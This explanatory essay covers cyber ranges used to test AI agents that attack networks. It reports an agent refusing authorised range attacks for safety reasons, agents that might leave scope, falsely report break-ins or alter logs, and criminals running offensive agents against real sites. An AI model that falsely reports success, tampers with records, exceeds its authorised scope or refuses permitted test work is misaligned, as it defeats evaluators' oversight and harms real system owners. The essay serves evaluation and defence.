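# Cyber ranges for testing AI agents that attack computer systems, and the conditions for using them

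## What is a cyber range, and what changes when an AI agent uses it?

A cyber range is a controlled network of real or virtual machines on which people can practise or measure attacks and defences without touching anyone's working systems. *A Survey of Cyber Ranges and Testbeds* (Davis and Magrath, 2013), a review for Australia's defence science agency, compares it to a shooting range. Armed forces have trained on cyber ranges since at least 2002. AI laboratories, government institutes and testing firms now use them to measure how far an AI model can get into a network on its own. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes going beyond measurement and restricting AI agents that attack to audited ranges.

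Live networks make poor test sites. An attack may bring down services that people need, and nobody controls a live network well enough to repeat a test under the same conditions. Davis and Magrath give both as reasons for building a separate network. Breaking into a computer without its owner's permission is also a crime in most countries. On a range, the operator has authority over every target, which is why *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page guide from NIST, the US standards institute, uses the phrase "safe, legal environment".

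The CRIS Working Group's *CRIS Cyber Range Lexicon*, a US Defense Department glossary from 2015, distinguishes between two kinds of machines on a cyber range. Participants may attack the machines designated as targets, but must leave alone those used to start, monitor and record the exercise.

### An example network and its parts

For example, an invented haulage firm might have 26 machines in three segments. A segment is a group of machines behind a firewall, which lets only certain connections through.

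| Segment | Machines | Reachable from |
|---|---|---|
| Outer | Public website, mail server | The attacker's machine |
| Office | Twenty staff computers, file server, internal wiki | The two outer machines |
| Core | Customer database, backup server | One administrator's computer in the office segment |

The attacker's machine sits outside all three segments, and the goal is to retrieve one marked record from the customer database. There is no direct route to the database, so the attacker has to take over a machine in the outer segment (a foothold), use it to reach the office segment, find the administrator's computer, and go on from there to the core. Moving from machine to machine inside a network is called lateral movement. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) sets similar requirements on a larger scale for its ranges at Fudan University: several layers, realistic roles for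 the machines, and restricted routes between them. Those ranges also include services with no weakness, because most services on a real network offer no way in.

The result depends heavily on what the attacker knows at the start. Liu and colleagues give the attacker only an entry address at the hardest setting. An easier setting adds a map of the network, and the easiest also adds hints and the specific known weaknesses. On the haulage network, an attacker with the map can skip most of the searching. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports what the attacker knew at the start.

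Ranges include simulated users because an attack would stand out at once on a network with no mail or logins. LARIAT, an American testbed that Davis and Magrath describe, drives its virtual users with Markov models, in which the probability of each next action depends only on the current state. A simulated clerk who has just opened a message might reply 30% of the time, open a file 20% of the time, and otherwise do nothing. To defend the network, some ranges also add antivirus software, decoy machines (honeypots), or an operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour.

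Scoring can be all or nothing, based on whether the attacker got the record, or it can give credit for progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes partial-credit scoring for The Last Ones, a range test from the UK AI Security Institute with 32 attack steps grouped into 9 milestones. An agent's claims of success also need checking, because it may report a break-in that never happened. Liu and colleagues' software looks for evidence on the running machines before it counts a success.

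Cyber ranges normally run logging and control on separate networks. The CRIS Working Group uses one network for the attacks, another for the organisers' commands and a third for data collection, so that neither commands nor measurement disturb the exercise. The separation also protects the results when an AI agent is attacking, because an agent that could reach the logs or the scoring machine could change the record of what it did.

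Finally, the operator resets the range by restoring every machine from a snapshot saved before the run (one attempt by one agent, from start to stop). Otherwise, a password stolen in one run might still be on the file server in the next, which would invalidate the second result.

### Simulation, emulation and single puzzles

In a simulation, a model represents the haulage firm's mail server as a state, such as "compromised", and a rule for the chance that a given type of attack succeeds. The attacker doesn't break into any real software. In an emulation, the mail server is a virtual machine (a computer imitated in software) that runs an actual mail program, and an attack works only if that program has a real flaw.

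Simulation is cheap and scales well. One commercial appliance in Davis and Magrath's survey could represent hundreds of thousands of hosts. Simulation's weakness is fidelity, the degree to which results carry over to real networks. The survey attributes the declining popularity of pure simulation partly to simulators that never showed the complexity of actual attacks. The rest of the decline came from cheaper hardware and better virtual machines. Many ranges combine simulation with virtual machines. An academic system of the period ran four full virtual machines beside a fifth that imitated up to 1,024 hosts in little detail.

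The CRIS Working Group treats emulation as a kind of simulation that accepts the same inputs and produces the same outputs as the original system. Davis and Magrath treat emulation and simulation as opposites, which is more convenient for AI tests. An agent that types real commands needs real replies, so a test of whether it can break in will almost always need emulation for at least the machines that matter to the test.

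A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is a self-contained hacking puzzle, much smaller than a range, that the player solves by retrieving a hidden string called the flag. *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, a 2024 guide by the testing firm Irregular, describes CTFs as a way to measure narrow skills, such as finding a flaw or writing the code to exploit it, typically against a single vulnerable server. It describes network evaluations as involving several connected components, which can test an operation from end to end.

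The haulage firm's mail server, on its own and with a planted flaw, would make a decent CTF. The player would know that a flaw existed and which machine had it. On the full network, the attacker has 26 machines to consider and may spend hours on one that leads nowhere. Liu and colleagues make roughly this objection to CTFs, which they say are easy to grade but leave out the chain of steps that makes up a realistic intrusion. CTFs and ranges differ in degree, though. The marked record in the customer database is itself a kind of flag, and a range with one obvious path through it is little more than a series of puzzles.

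### From military exercises to tests of AI models

LARIAT dates back to 1997. In 2002 and 2003, the US Air Force held its Black Demon exercises on the SIMTEX range, where participants defended simulated networks against the National Security Agency and other Air Force squadrons. Operators could reset the range's automated attack scenarios in under ten minutes.

The US National Cyber Range was much larger. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed it between 2009 and 2012 and handed it to the Defense Department's Test Resource Management Center in October 2012, according to Tamburello's *Test & Evaluation Lessons Learned at the National Cyber Range* (2016). The center's archived page, *National Cyber Range*, gives its capacity as up to 40,000 nodes and four independent tests at once, each at its own level of secrecy. Staff built a network to the customer's specification, let the customer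 use malware on it without restriction, and wiped every machine afterwards. The range has since grown into several linked facilities. The center's *National Cyber Range Complex* lists their uses as testing, training and mission rehearsal.

NATO's best-known exercise, Locked Shields, has taken place every year since 2010. In the 2026 edition, 16 teams spent two days defending an invented country against about 8,000 attacks, and more than 4,000 people from 41 nations took part, according to the organisers (CCDCOE, *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn*, 2026). The year before, SecurityWeek (2025) reported 8,000 virtual systems on a range operated by the foundation CR14. NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise used CR14's Tallinn site later in 2025, with over 1,300 participants, according to Fiorenza's news item for the defence publisher Janes, *Special Report*.

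Ranges for AI models are small by comparison. The eight that Liu and colleagues released in June 2026 have 156 internal hosts in total, an average of about twenty each, which is close to the number in the haulage firm's network. Their designers built them to be run repeatedly, so the software deploys a range, runs an agent in it, checks the result and resets everything, with no human team attacking or defending.

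### What an offensive agent consists of

An offensive agent is a large language model with tools and a control program that lets it plan and carry out attacks over many steps. By itself, the model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot interact with a network. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model becomes an agent with the addition of memory, tools, and a loop of planning, acting and reviewing the result.

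The control program, which researchers also call a harness or scaffold, runs the loop. On the haulage network, for example, it first sends the model a description of the task. The model replies with a command, such as one that lists the services on the public website. The control program runs that command on the attacker's machine, adds the output to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or uses up its budget. The agent often has the same tools as a human tester, such as Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with hundreds of security programs.

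Testers set the budget in steps or in tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. The budget for The Last Ones was up to 100 million tokens per attempt. No current model can hold that much text at once, so the control program periodically replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. The summary may leave out something the agent needs, such as a password, which can set the agent back by hours. Because the budget and the control program both affect the outcome, Liu and colleagues report results for pairs of model and control program, such as GPT-5.5 with Codex, and give each pair the same step budget.

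Three further terms come up constantly in this field.

A test's scope is the systems and actions it authorises. On the haulage network, the three segments are in scope, but the scoring machine, the logs, the computers that host the virtual machines and the outside world are not. Organisers of military exercises set such limits in rules of engagement, which they give to both sides. An agent receives the limits as text in its task description, which does not by itself prevent the agent from breaking them.

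A zero-day vulnerability is a weakness that the software's maker does not yet know about, and so has had zero days to repair. A one-day vulnerability is already public. Liu and colleagues include both kinds. Because an emulated range runs real software, an agent may also find a weakness that nobody planted. One of their agents found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a program for generating images. Such a flaw exists on every computer with the affected version, so a range can contain an agent perfectly and still produce information that would be dangerous outside.

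Cyber classifiers are filters that a model's developer uses to detect and block requests for help with attacks. Zhuo and colleagues doubt that filters of this general type can handle agents, since a harmful operation may consist of steps that each look innocent. Testers often switch the classifiers off because they want to know what the model can do, and they learn little about that from a refusal. The model then has one fewer safeguard during the test than in the product that customers use.

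### How an agent differs from a human trainee

The range was designed for people, and several things that kept people in check came from outside it.

The most obvious change is the number of runs. Locked Shields gathers 16 teams for two days a year. Testing six AI systems on eight ranges, with three runs for each pairing, takes 144 runs, and an operator with enough hardware can run thousands at once. More runs give more reliable statistics and make rare behaviour easier to detect. If an agent goes out of scope in one run in a thousand, 3,000 independent runs have about a 95% chance of showing it at least once, while a class of thirty trainees with the same habit would probably never show it. However, any mistake in the range's configuration is also repeated in every copy of the range.

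Supervision is also harder with an AI agent. A military exercise has a white team, whose members watch for breaches of the rules and can step in. Zhuo and colleagues warn that agents may cause failures faster than humans can respond. Their warning is about real attacks, but supervisors at a range face the same problem. A budget of 100 million tokens is roughly 75 million words, which would take about 5,000 hours to read at an ordinary speed. Even if nine-tenths of that is the model rereading its own history, a single run leaves 500 hours of reading. Supervisors can read samples and set automatic alarms, but they cannot read everything the agent does as it happens.

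Legal deterrence also works differently when the attacker is an agent. A trainee who attacks a hospital from a training room knows they risk dismissal and prosecution. A court cannot try an agent, so any legal deterrent has to work through the people and organisations that run it, who may learn of the attack only afterwards.

The difference between human trainees and AI agents that seems hardest to remove is that an agent may not be able to tell whether its targets are real. Trainees know they are on a range because they signed up for it. An agent has only the text in its conversation, and a good range returns the same text as a real network would. The National Cyber Range even imitated parts of the public internet, including web and mail servers. Greater realism makes a test more informative, but it also gives the agent fewer clues that it is being tested. The operator can state in the task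 description that everything is simulated, but if a configuration error then opens a route to a real company, as happened in 2026, the agent reaches that company's systems after being told they are simulated.

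## Why teach AI agents to attack, and why confine them to ranges?

The simplest way to avoid accidents with offensive agents would be not to build any. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues argued that defenders can't afford that choice. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI agents make it profitable to attack many small targets, even if most attempts fail.
2. The safeguards that developers put on their models don't stop attackers who control models of their own.
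3. Defenders therefore need offensive agents too, to predict how such attacks will go.
4. Building those agents is defensible only under strict governance, which includes keeping them inside audited cyber ranges.

The position paper reports no new experiments, so its premises depend on other people's evidence, much of which appeared after February.

### The economics of small targets

A skilled intruder's time costs much the same whether the victim is rich or poor, so attackers have either spent months on a few valuable targets or used the same crude attack on everyone. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) models the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building a working attack on it. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not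 a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have mostly ignored programs with few users.

Agents make it cheaper to find and exploit weaknesses. They may also raise the profit per victim, because a language model can read a victim's files and look for anything the victim would pay to keep private. Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. The models found over 600 passwords, while a conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300. The models cost $60 to $100 to run and the scanner cost $1.50, so in 2025 the extra passwords weren't obviously worth the money.

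Zhuo and colleagues have in mind a criminal group that has technical skill but too few people, and that lacks the resources of a state. If each attempt costs the group *c*, succeeds with probability *p*, and brings in *G* when it succeeds, the average profit per attempt is *pG* − *c*. This is positive when *p* is greater than *c*/*G*, the break-even success rate. The figures below are invented to show how this rate changes.

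| Attacker and target | Cost per attempt | Gain per success | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled person, small haulage firm | $4,000 | $2,000 | 200% (can never pay) |
| Team of people, large bank | $100,000 | $5,000,000 | 2% |
| AI agent, small haulage firm | $4 | $2,000 | 0.2% |

An agent that fails 99 times in 100 would still be profitable here, since a thousand attempts would cost $4,000 and ten successes would bring in $20,000. This is why Zhuo and colleagues say that agents needn't be expert hackers to be effective attackers. A cost of a few dollars per attempt is plausible, since one run of the prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) cost about $0.70 at GPT-5's prices.

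The weak spot in the calculation is *G*, because an attacker who breaks in still has to get paid. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a ransomware group with a 10% chance of technical success per attack and a 30% chance that the victim then pays. At those rates, the group needs 400 attacks a year to collect 12 ransoms. If only 30% of the haulage firms pay, the average gain per break-in falls from $2,000 to $600 and the break-even rate rises to about 0.7%. If each break-in also takes $500 worth of someone's time, the gain falls to $100 and the break-even rate rises to 4%.

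That last cost may matter most. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of criminal forums, describes the "boring" work of administration, customer management and turning access into cash as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses, and cheaper break-ins don't remove that barrier.

One experiment measured both the cost of searching for flaws and the money an attacker could take by exploiting them. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research fellowships, ran agents against 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The agents worked only in simulation. Running GPT-5 cost $1.22 per contract, and it found two exploitable flaws, worth $1,847 each on average. An attacker would therefore break even by finding such flaws in 0.066% of contracts,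 and GPT-5 found them in 0.070%.

The agent therefore made only a narrow profit of $109 per flaw. With two successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.009% to 0.25%, so the rate could easily be low enough to produce a loss. If GPT-5 had found only the more valuable flaw, it would have lost about $1,000. Smart contracts are also unusually good targets for an attacker, because a successful exploit yields money immediately, without a ransom negotiation. However, Xiao and colleagues expect costs to fall, because an attacker could skip unpromising contracts and newer models need fewer tokens per exploit.

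The simple calculation also leaves out competition for the money. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. A well-meaning hacker emptied the other contract first and returned the funds to their owners. If many attackers run similar agents, each can expect to gain less per success.

Between late September and October 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites and broke into over 100, according to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*. Snorre Fagerland, the researcher at the security company NorForge who discovered the campaign, estimated that the tokens cost roughly $5,000. With a success rate of around 8%, that is about $4 per site and $50 per break-in. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that the $50 figure is an unconfirmed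 estimate.

Nobody has published what the hacker earned. According to Fagerland, the hacker wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems for later theft, but one victim, the appliance maker SharkNinja, said the agents had reached only a standalone site with product support information. Several victims were large companies, though the sites could be minor. The campaign is good evidence that agents can break into many neglected systems for a few dollars each, but it doesn't yet show that doing so is profitable.

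### Which attackers can get past the safeguards?

Zhuo and colleagues examine five kinds of safeguard and find each inadequate. Developers can filter attack code out of the training data, but the model keeps its general skill at reasoning about software. Retraining can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and it takes few resources for anyone who has the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Edits to a model's internal representations may not hold up in unfamiliar situations. Output filters can miss an attack split into innocent-looking steps. Access controls stop working once the weights are published or leaked.

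The argument is hard to dispute for attackers who run the model on their own machines, because they can switch the filters off. Zhuo and colleagues also claim more broadly that adversaries in general bypass safeguards easily, but the evidence for that is weaker. Hughes and colleagues found that most criminals who took up AI used mainstream products, and that the guardrails on those products had some effect.

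By autumn, some attackers had found ways round these safeguards. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributed the low cost of AI-assisted attacks largely to free attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The hacker whom Fagerland watched seems to have used Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If so, the hacker never encountered any refusals built into Anthropic's own models. Safeguards on commercial models probably still slow down attackers who have no alternative, but that group is shrinking.

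### Why defenders would want an agent that attacks

Companies have long paid people to break into their systems and report how they did it, a practice called penetration testing. Zhuo and colleagues want to do the same at the speed and scale of AI attackers. They argue that tools for detecting weaknesses do not reliably predict which ones an attacker will use. On the haulage firm's network, a scanner might list 300 weaknesses. An offensive agent could show that one of them, combined with a reused password, gives access to the customer database, so the firm would know what to repair first.

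It's less clear that the attacks seen so far call for anything this advanced. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. A firm can patch its mail server without having an agent demonstrate the break-in. But the agency also warned that attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Agents are good at the tedious work of searching a large network for such things. In July 2026 Futurescot reported that the NCSC itself envisions "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against attacks in real time.

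### The three mechanisms

Even if defenders need offensive agents, a leaked or misused one could do the damage it was meant to prevent. Zhuo and colleagues propose three mechanisms to limit that risk while keeping the benefit to defenders.

**Release by measured capability.** Developers would treat each version of an offensive model as high-risk, test its attacking skill on standard measures, and assign it to a tier that determines where it may run and what it may do there.

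**Restriction to audited ranges.** Offensive agents would run only in faithful copies of real systems, with strict network isolation and limits on their tools. Each agent would get only the permissions its task requires. The range would keep tamper-evident logs of every tool call and every failure. Defenders could use these logs to learn how the attack unfolded.

**Conversion into defensive-only agents.** The offensive agent would find a weakness and confirm that it can be exploited. Its operators would turn the record of the attack into patch suggestions and regression tests, which check that a repaired flaw hasn't come back. Separate agents, built only to detect, diagnose and repair, would use the results outside the range. Zhuo and colleagues don't test whether a record of attacks makes a better defender.

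For the haulage firm, this would mean building a copy of its network, having an offensive agent break into the copy, and having a defensive-only agent repair the real network. An ordinary penetration tester would have worked on the real network, with the owner's permission. Confinement therefore has a drawback, which is greatest for the small, unusual systems that most worry Zhuo and colleagues, because nobody has copied them.

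The proposal is an outline that leaves out most of what an operator or a regulator would need. Zhuo and colleagues don't say who would audit the ranges, against what standard, or how often. They also don't say how many tiers there should be, who assigns them, or what should happen after a failure, such as whether the operator must stop testing, tell anyone, or move the agent to a stricter tier.

Assigning models to tiers would also require better measurements than the field had in February. In Zhuo and colleagues' table of benchmarks, the best agents' scores for generating attacks range from 0.2% on one test to 54.5% on another, so a model's tier could depend mainly on which test the assessor picked. Zhuo and colleagues concede that the benchmarks don't cover important steps such as chaining several exploits.

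AI companies have had similar trouble with their own thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body, finds that most company policies set two thresholds, one for a model that significantly helps non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks and one for a model that can carry out a whole attack by itself. The companies haven't settled what "significantly" means. Meta's first threshold is the automated takeover of a corporate network protected according to best practice, but the Forum notes little agreement on what best practice is. Companies mostly use these thresholds to decide when to add safeguards. Zhuo and colleagues would use similar measurements to decide where an agent may run at all, so a vague threshold would do more harm.

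### Three reasons to doubt the need

Zhuo and colleagues answer three alternative views, and events during 2026 bear on all of them.

**Attackers may not adopt AI agents.** Attacks require stealth and reliability, and agents are erratic. Zhuo and colleagues reply that criminals have always adopted cheap automation, such as phishing kits, before it worked well.

In March, the evidence supported the doubters. Hughes and colleagues drew on more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels and found that AI had caused little disruption. It had mainly helped with frauds that were already automated, such as manipulating search results. Skilled criminals used it for routine coding, while beginners got more from ready-made scripts than from AI. Collier told industry "don't panic yet" in an announcement from the University of Edinburgh.

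By November, the NCSC was reporting a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The FBI warned that criminals had been using ARTEX, a free AI program for penetration testing, since at least August, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). Fagerland found about two dozen installations of another free program, Cairn, in malicious use, counting only those whose owners had accidentally left them visible on the web. The security company TrendAI described an operation with 44 agents that had run the same automated checks for weaknesses on at least 19 organisations, according to NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.

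The two sets of findings are partly compatible. Hughes and colleagues studied underground forums, not organised crime groups or state hackers, and their data end before the autumn. Some of the later reports come from companies that sell defences against AI attacks, though the FBI and the NCSC sell no such products. The doubters now look wrong about uptake, but they were right about stealth, since the NCSC says that current tools are noisy and easy to detect.

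**AI progress may stall.** Zhuo and colleagues accept that it could, but argue that planning on it would be reckless. A better answer is that the attackers in autumn 2026 used models that were already available, and a halt in progress wouldn't take those away. A halt would still matter for the most severe predictions. Nicholas Butts, a policy director at Microsoft, told NDTV that AI is still not a better hacker than the best human. But the economic premise doesn't require expert-level agents, and AI attack capabilities have advanced anyway. In November, Google's threat researchers reported the first attackers they had seen automate the whole process of finding and exploiting weaknesses, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026).

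**Offensive agents may be too hard to train.** Records of complex real attacks are scarce, experts take a long time to label weaknesses, and general-purpose agents aren't used to specialist security tools. Zhuo and colleagues answer that ranges can supply the missing data. A range records every step of an attack, and it gives a clear signal for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) because an exploit either works or doesn't. Some tests give a finer signal than success or failure. *CyberChainBench* (2026) has agents reproduce past thefts from smart contracts and scores each by its profit as a share of a reference profit, with no penalty for failed attempts.

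The attackers of 2026 seem to have avoided the training problem. The hacker in the Reuters report gave the agents instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters and relied on existing models and a free control program. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations. Earlier in the year, the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, had still attributed the danger to "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", in The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

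This defeats the objection but weakens part of the proposal. Zhuo and colleagues want the field to move from agents that follow a workflow to agents trained specifically to attack. If ordinary models are enough for attackers, defenders could learn a lot about those attacks by running the same models on a range, without training anything more dangerous. The case for specially trained agents then depends on attacks that nobody has seen yet.

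### Does building offensive agents spread the capability?

The software behind the autumn's attacks came largely from people who wanted to improve security. The NCSC describes the attackers' programs as tools "originally designed for red teaming", which means attacking a system to test it. Anyone could download ARTEX, Cairn and several similar programs for free. This suggests that teaching AI to hack also equips criminals, whatever the reason for teaching it.

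Zhuo and colleagues reply that their proposal would keep the offensive agents in ranges and release only the defensive ones. They also argue that attackers will develop the capability anyway, so holding back would leave only the defenders unprepared. Xiao and colleagues gave much the same reason for publishing their smart-contract benchmark, saying that attackers already have strong financial incentives to build such tools.

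Publication probably helps criminals more than the second reply suggests. Hughes and colleagues point out that criminal groups rarely invent new attack techniques because they lack the research money and skills. Instead, they adapt what academics, security companies and governments produce. Some attackers did build their own agents in 2026, but many used a free one. Even if criminals would eventually have built such agents themselves, publication probably saved them time that defenders could have used to patch their systems.

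The first reply is stronger, because nobody had confined ARTEX or Cairn to a range. Their misuse supports confinement at least as much as it counts against building offensive agents. But it isn't clear that the proposed rules would have covered them. Both are control programs, and Cairn is a general problem-solver that wasn't designed for crime. Zhuo and colleagues' tiers apply to models, and their restriction to ranges applies to complete agents. A published control program becomes a complete agent only when someone else connects it to a model, and by then its author can't control where it runs. Zhuo and colleagues also call for better control programs and toolsets for testing offensive agents, but they don't say whether those should stay inside the range too.

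## How are AI agents tested on ranges, and what have the tests found?

Zhuo and colleagues want to sort offensive agents into tiers by measured skill, which requires a test that separates strong attackers from weak ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run at least a dozen models on one such test, its own 32-step range called The Last Ones.

AISI used to rely mostly on CTFs. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk about the institute's first ranges, explains why it began using them. CTFs are small, usually run only on Linux and rarely include monitoring. Because they are meant to entertain, they also leave out the tedious exploration involved in a real intrusion, which Ghanem thinks is especially worth measuring. He suggests that few suitable ranges existed because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

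### A run of The Last Ones

The network has about 20 machines in four segments. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no passwords. A real attacker would first have to get that connection, for instance by tricking an employee, but AISI's ranges leave that stage out. The agent surveys the network, finds a weakness, steals credentials and moves from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database and controls the whole network.

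AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for all 32 steps. The steps form a chain, so an agent that gets stuck on step 12 is never tested on the remaining 20. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run that uses the full budget of 100 million tokens costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

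AISI reports how many runs reached the end and how many steps the average run completed. A small gain in an agent's reliability at each step could double the number of completed attacks. If an agent had the same independent chance of passing each of the 32 steps, it would complete about 30% of runs with a 96.3% chance per step, and about 60% with a 98.4% chance. This is only a rough guide, because real agents can retry a step and some steps are much harder than others.

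The average number of steps can also be misleading. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 finished none and averaged 16. Most of that lead comes from the three complete runs, which account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps. Its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

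### Results on AISI's first two ranges

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026. By May, AISI had tested a newer saved version of the model, which finished 6 of 10 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* had earlier reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

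| Model | Runs completed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first Mythos checkpoint and GPT-5.5 failed it, but they got stuck on the ordinary office computers that come before the industrial equipment, so their failures are almost no evidence of whether they could attack the equipment itself. The newer Mythos checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

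In July, AISI published results for two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 got as far on The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell from the progress curves whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep following a long plan. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

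### How much can ten runs prove?

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate which true success rates are reasonably compatible with the results of a small number of attempts. Both Mythos Preview's first checkpoint and the newer one could plausibly have had a true success rate of 50%.

Overlapping intervals alone don't prove that two results are compatible, so it is better to test the difference directly. Fisher's exact test shows that if the two checkpoints were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur by chance about 37% of the time. Even a gap at least as large as the one between Opus 4.6's 0 of 10 and Mythos Preview's 3 of 10 would occur about 21% of the time if those models were equally good. The newer checkpoint may well be better, since it also completed Cooling Tower, but the results on The Last Ones alone are weak evidence for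 that.

AISI would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. At Opus 4.6's price, the 84 runs for two checkpoints would cost about $7,000, which is not much for a government institute. Time may be a tighter limit than money. Ghanem says that AISI often gets only a short period with a model before its release. AISI has published optstop, a free tool that continues testing where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is good enough.

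Small samples make it hard to rank models from such results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics of Anthropic's claims about Mythos pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on various cyber tests. On The Last Ones, ten runs per model are too few to show either that the two are equal or that one is better.

All ten runs take place on the same network, so the interval covers only chance differences between runs. A model might be good at exploiting the weaknesses in The Last Ones but poor at exploiting those in another company's network. Finding out would require testing the model on more ranges rather than running more tests on this one.

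### Eight public ranges

In AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues test two stages of an attack separately. In the first stage, the agent gets the address of a web application and looks for flaws in it. This stage uses 15 real applications, with 110 flaws on the scoring list. Of these, 56 were already public, 18 had not been disclosed, and the designers planted the other 36. In the second stage, the agent gets the address of an entry machine and tries to take over the network behind it. This stage uses eight ranges with 156 machines in total, of which 43 lie on an attack route and the rest are decoys.

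The agent can take up to 150 steps on each web application and 500 on each range. A step here is one action by the agent, whereas in The Last Ones it is one stage of the attack. Liu and colleagues also stop every run after two hours. The scores below come from three runs per agent at the hardest setting.

| Model and control program | Web flaws, average run | Web flaws, any of three runs | Range targets, average run | Range targets, any of three runs |
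|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max with Qwen Code | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Claude Code | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 with Claude Code | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 with Kimi Code | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

GPT-5.5 was clearly ahead on the ranges. The percentages are consistent with 41 scored targets, so each target would be worth about 2.4 points in a single run. The next four systems' average scores are within 3.7 points of each other, or less than two targets, so their order means little. Liu and colleagues left out 12 runs in which Opus 4.7 refused to attack for safety reasons, so its score measures its ability only when it doesn't refuse.

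The same agent often got very different results on the same target. GPT-5.5 found 31 web flaws across its three runs, but it found only 17 of them in more than one run. On one range, it tried to take over a machine using a ready-made attack program and failed, then succeeded in another run by writing its own. The "any of three runs" columns are probably more relevant to a defender, since an attacker can try again.

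Most of the web failures happened because agents didn't explore far enough. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that were two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six interactions away. On the ranges, agents wasted effort on machines with no weakness and tended to take over machines without searching them properly. In one case, an agent broke into a company wiki but never searched it for the credentials that would have let it go further.

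Hints helped, but a network map made little difference for several agents because they still had to work out which machine was weak and how to reach it. At the easiest setting, GPT-5.5's average on the ranges rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. In the web test, being told the locations and types of the flaws doubled its score to 33.0%. Agents earned no points for finding valid flaws that weren't on the scoring list, such as the one in ComfyUI.

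### A hardened range with no planted route

The designers of The Last Ones deliberately included a route to the database, but AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no such route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that blocks attacks on individual machines.

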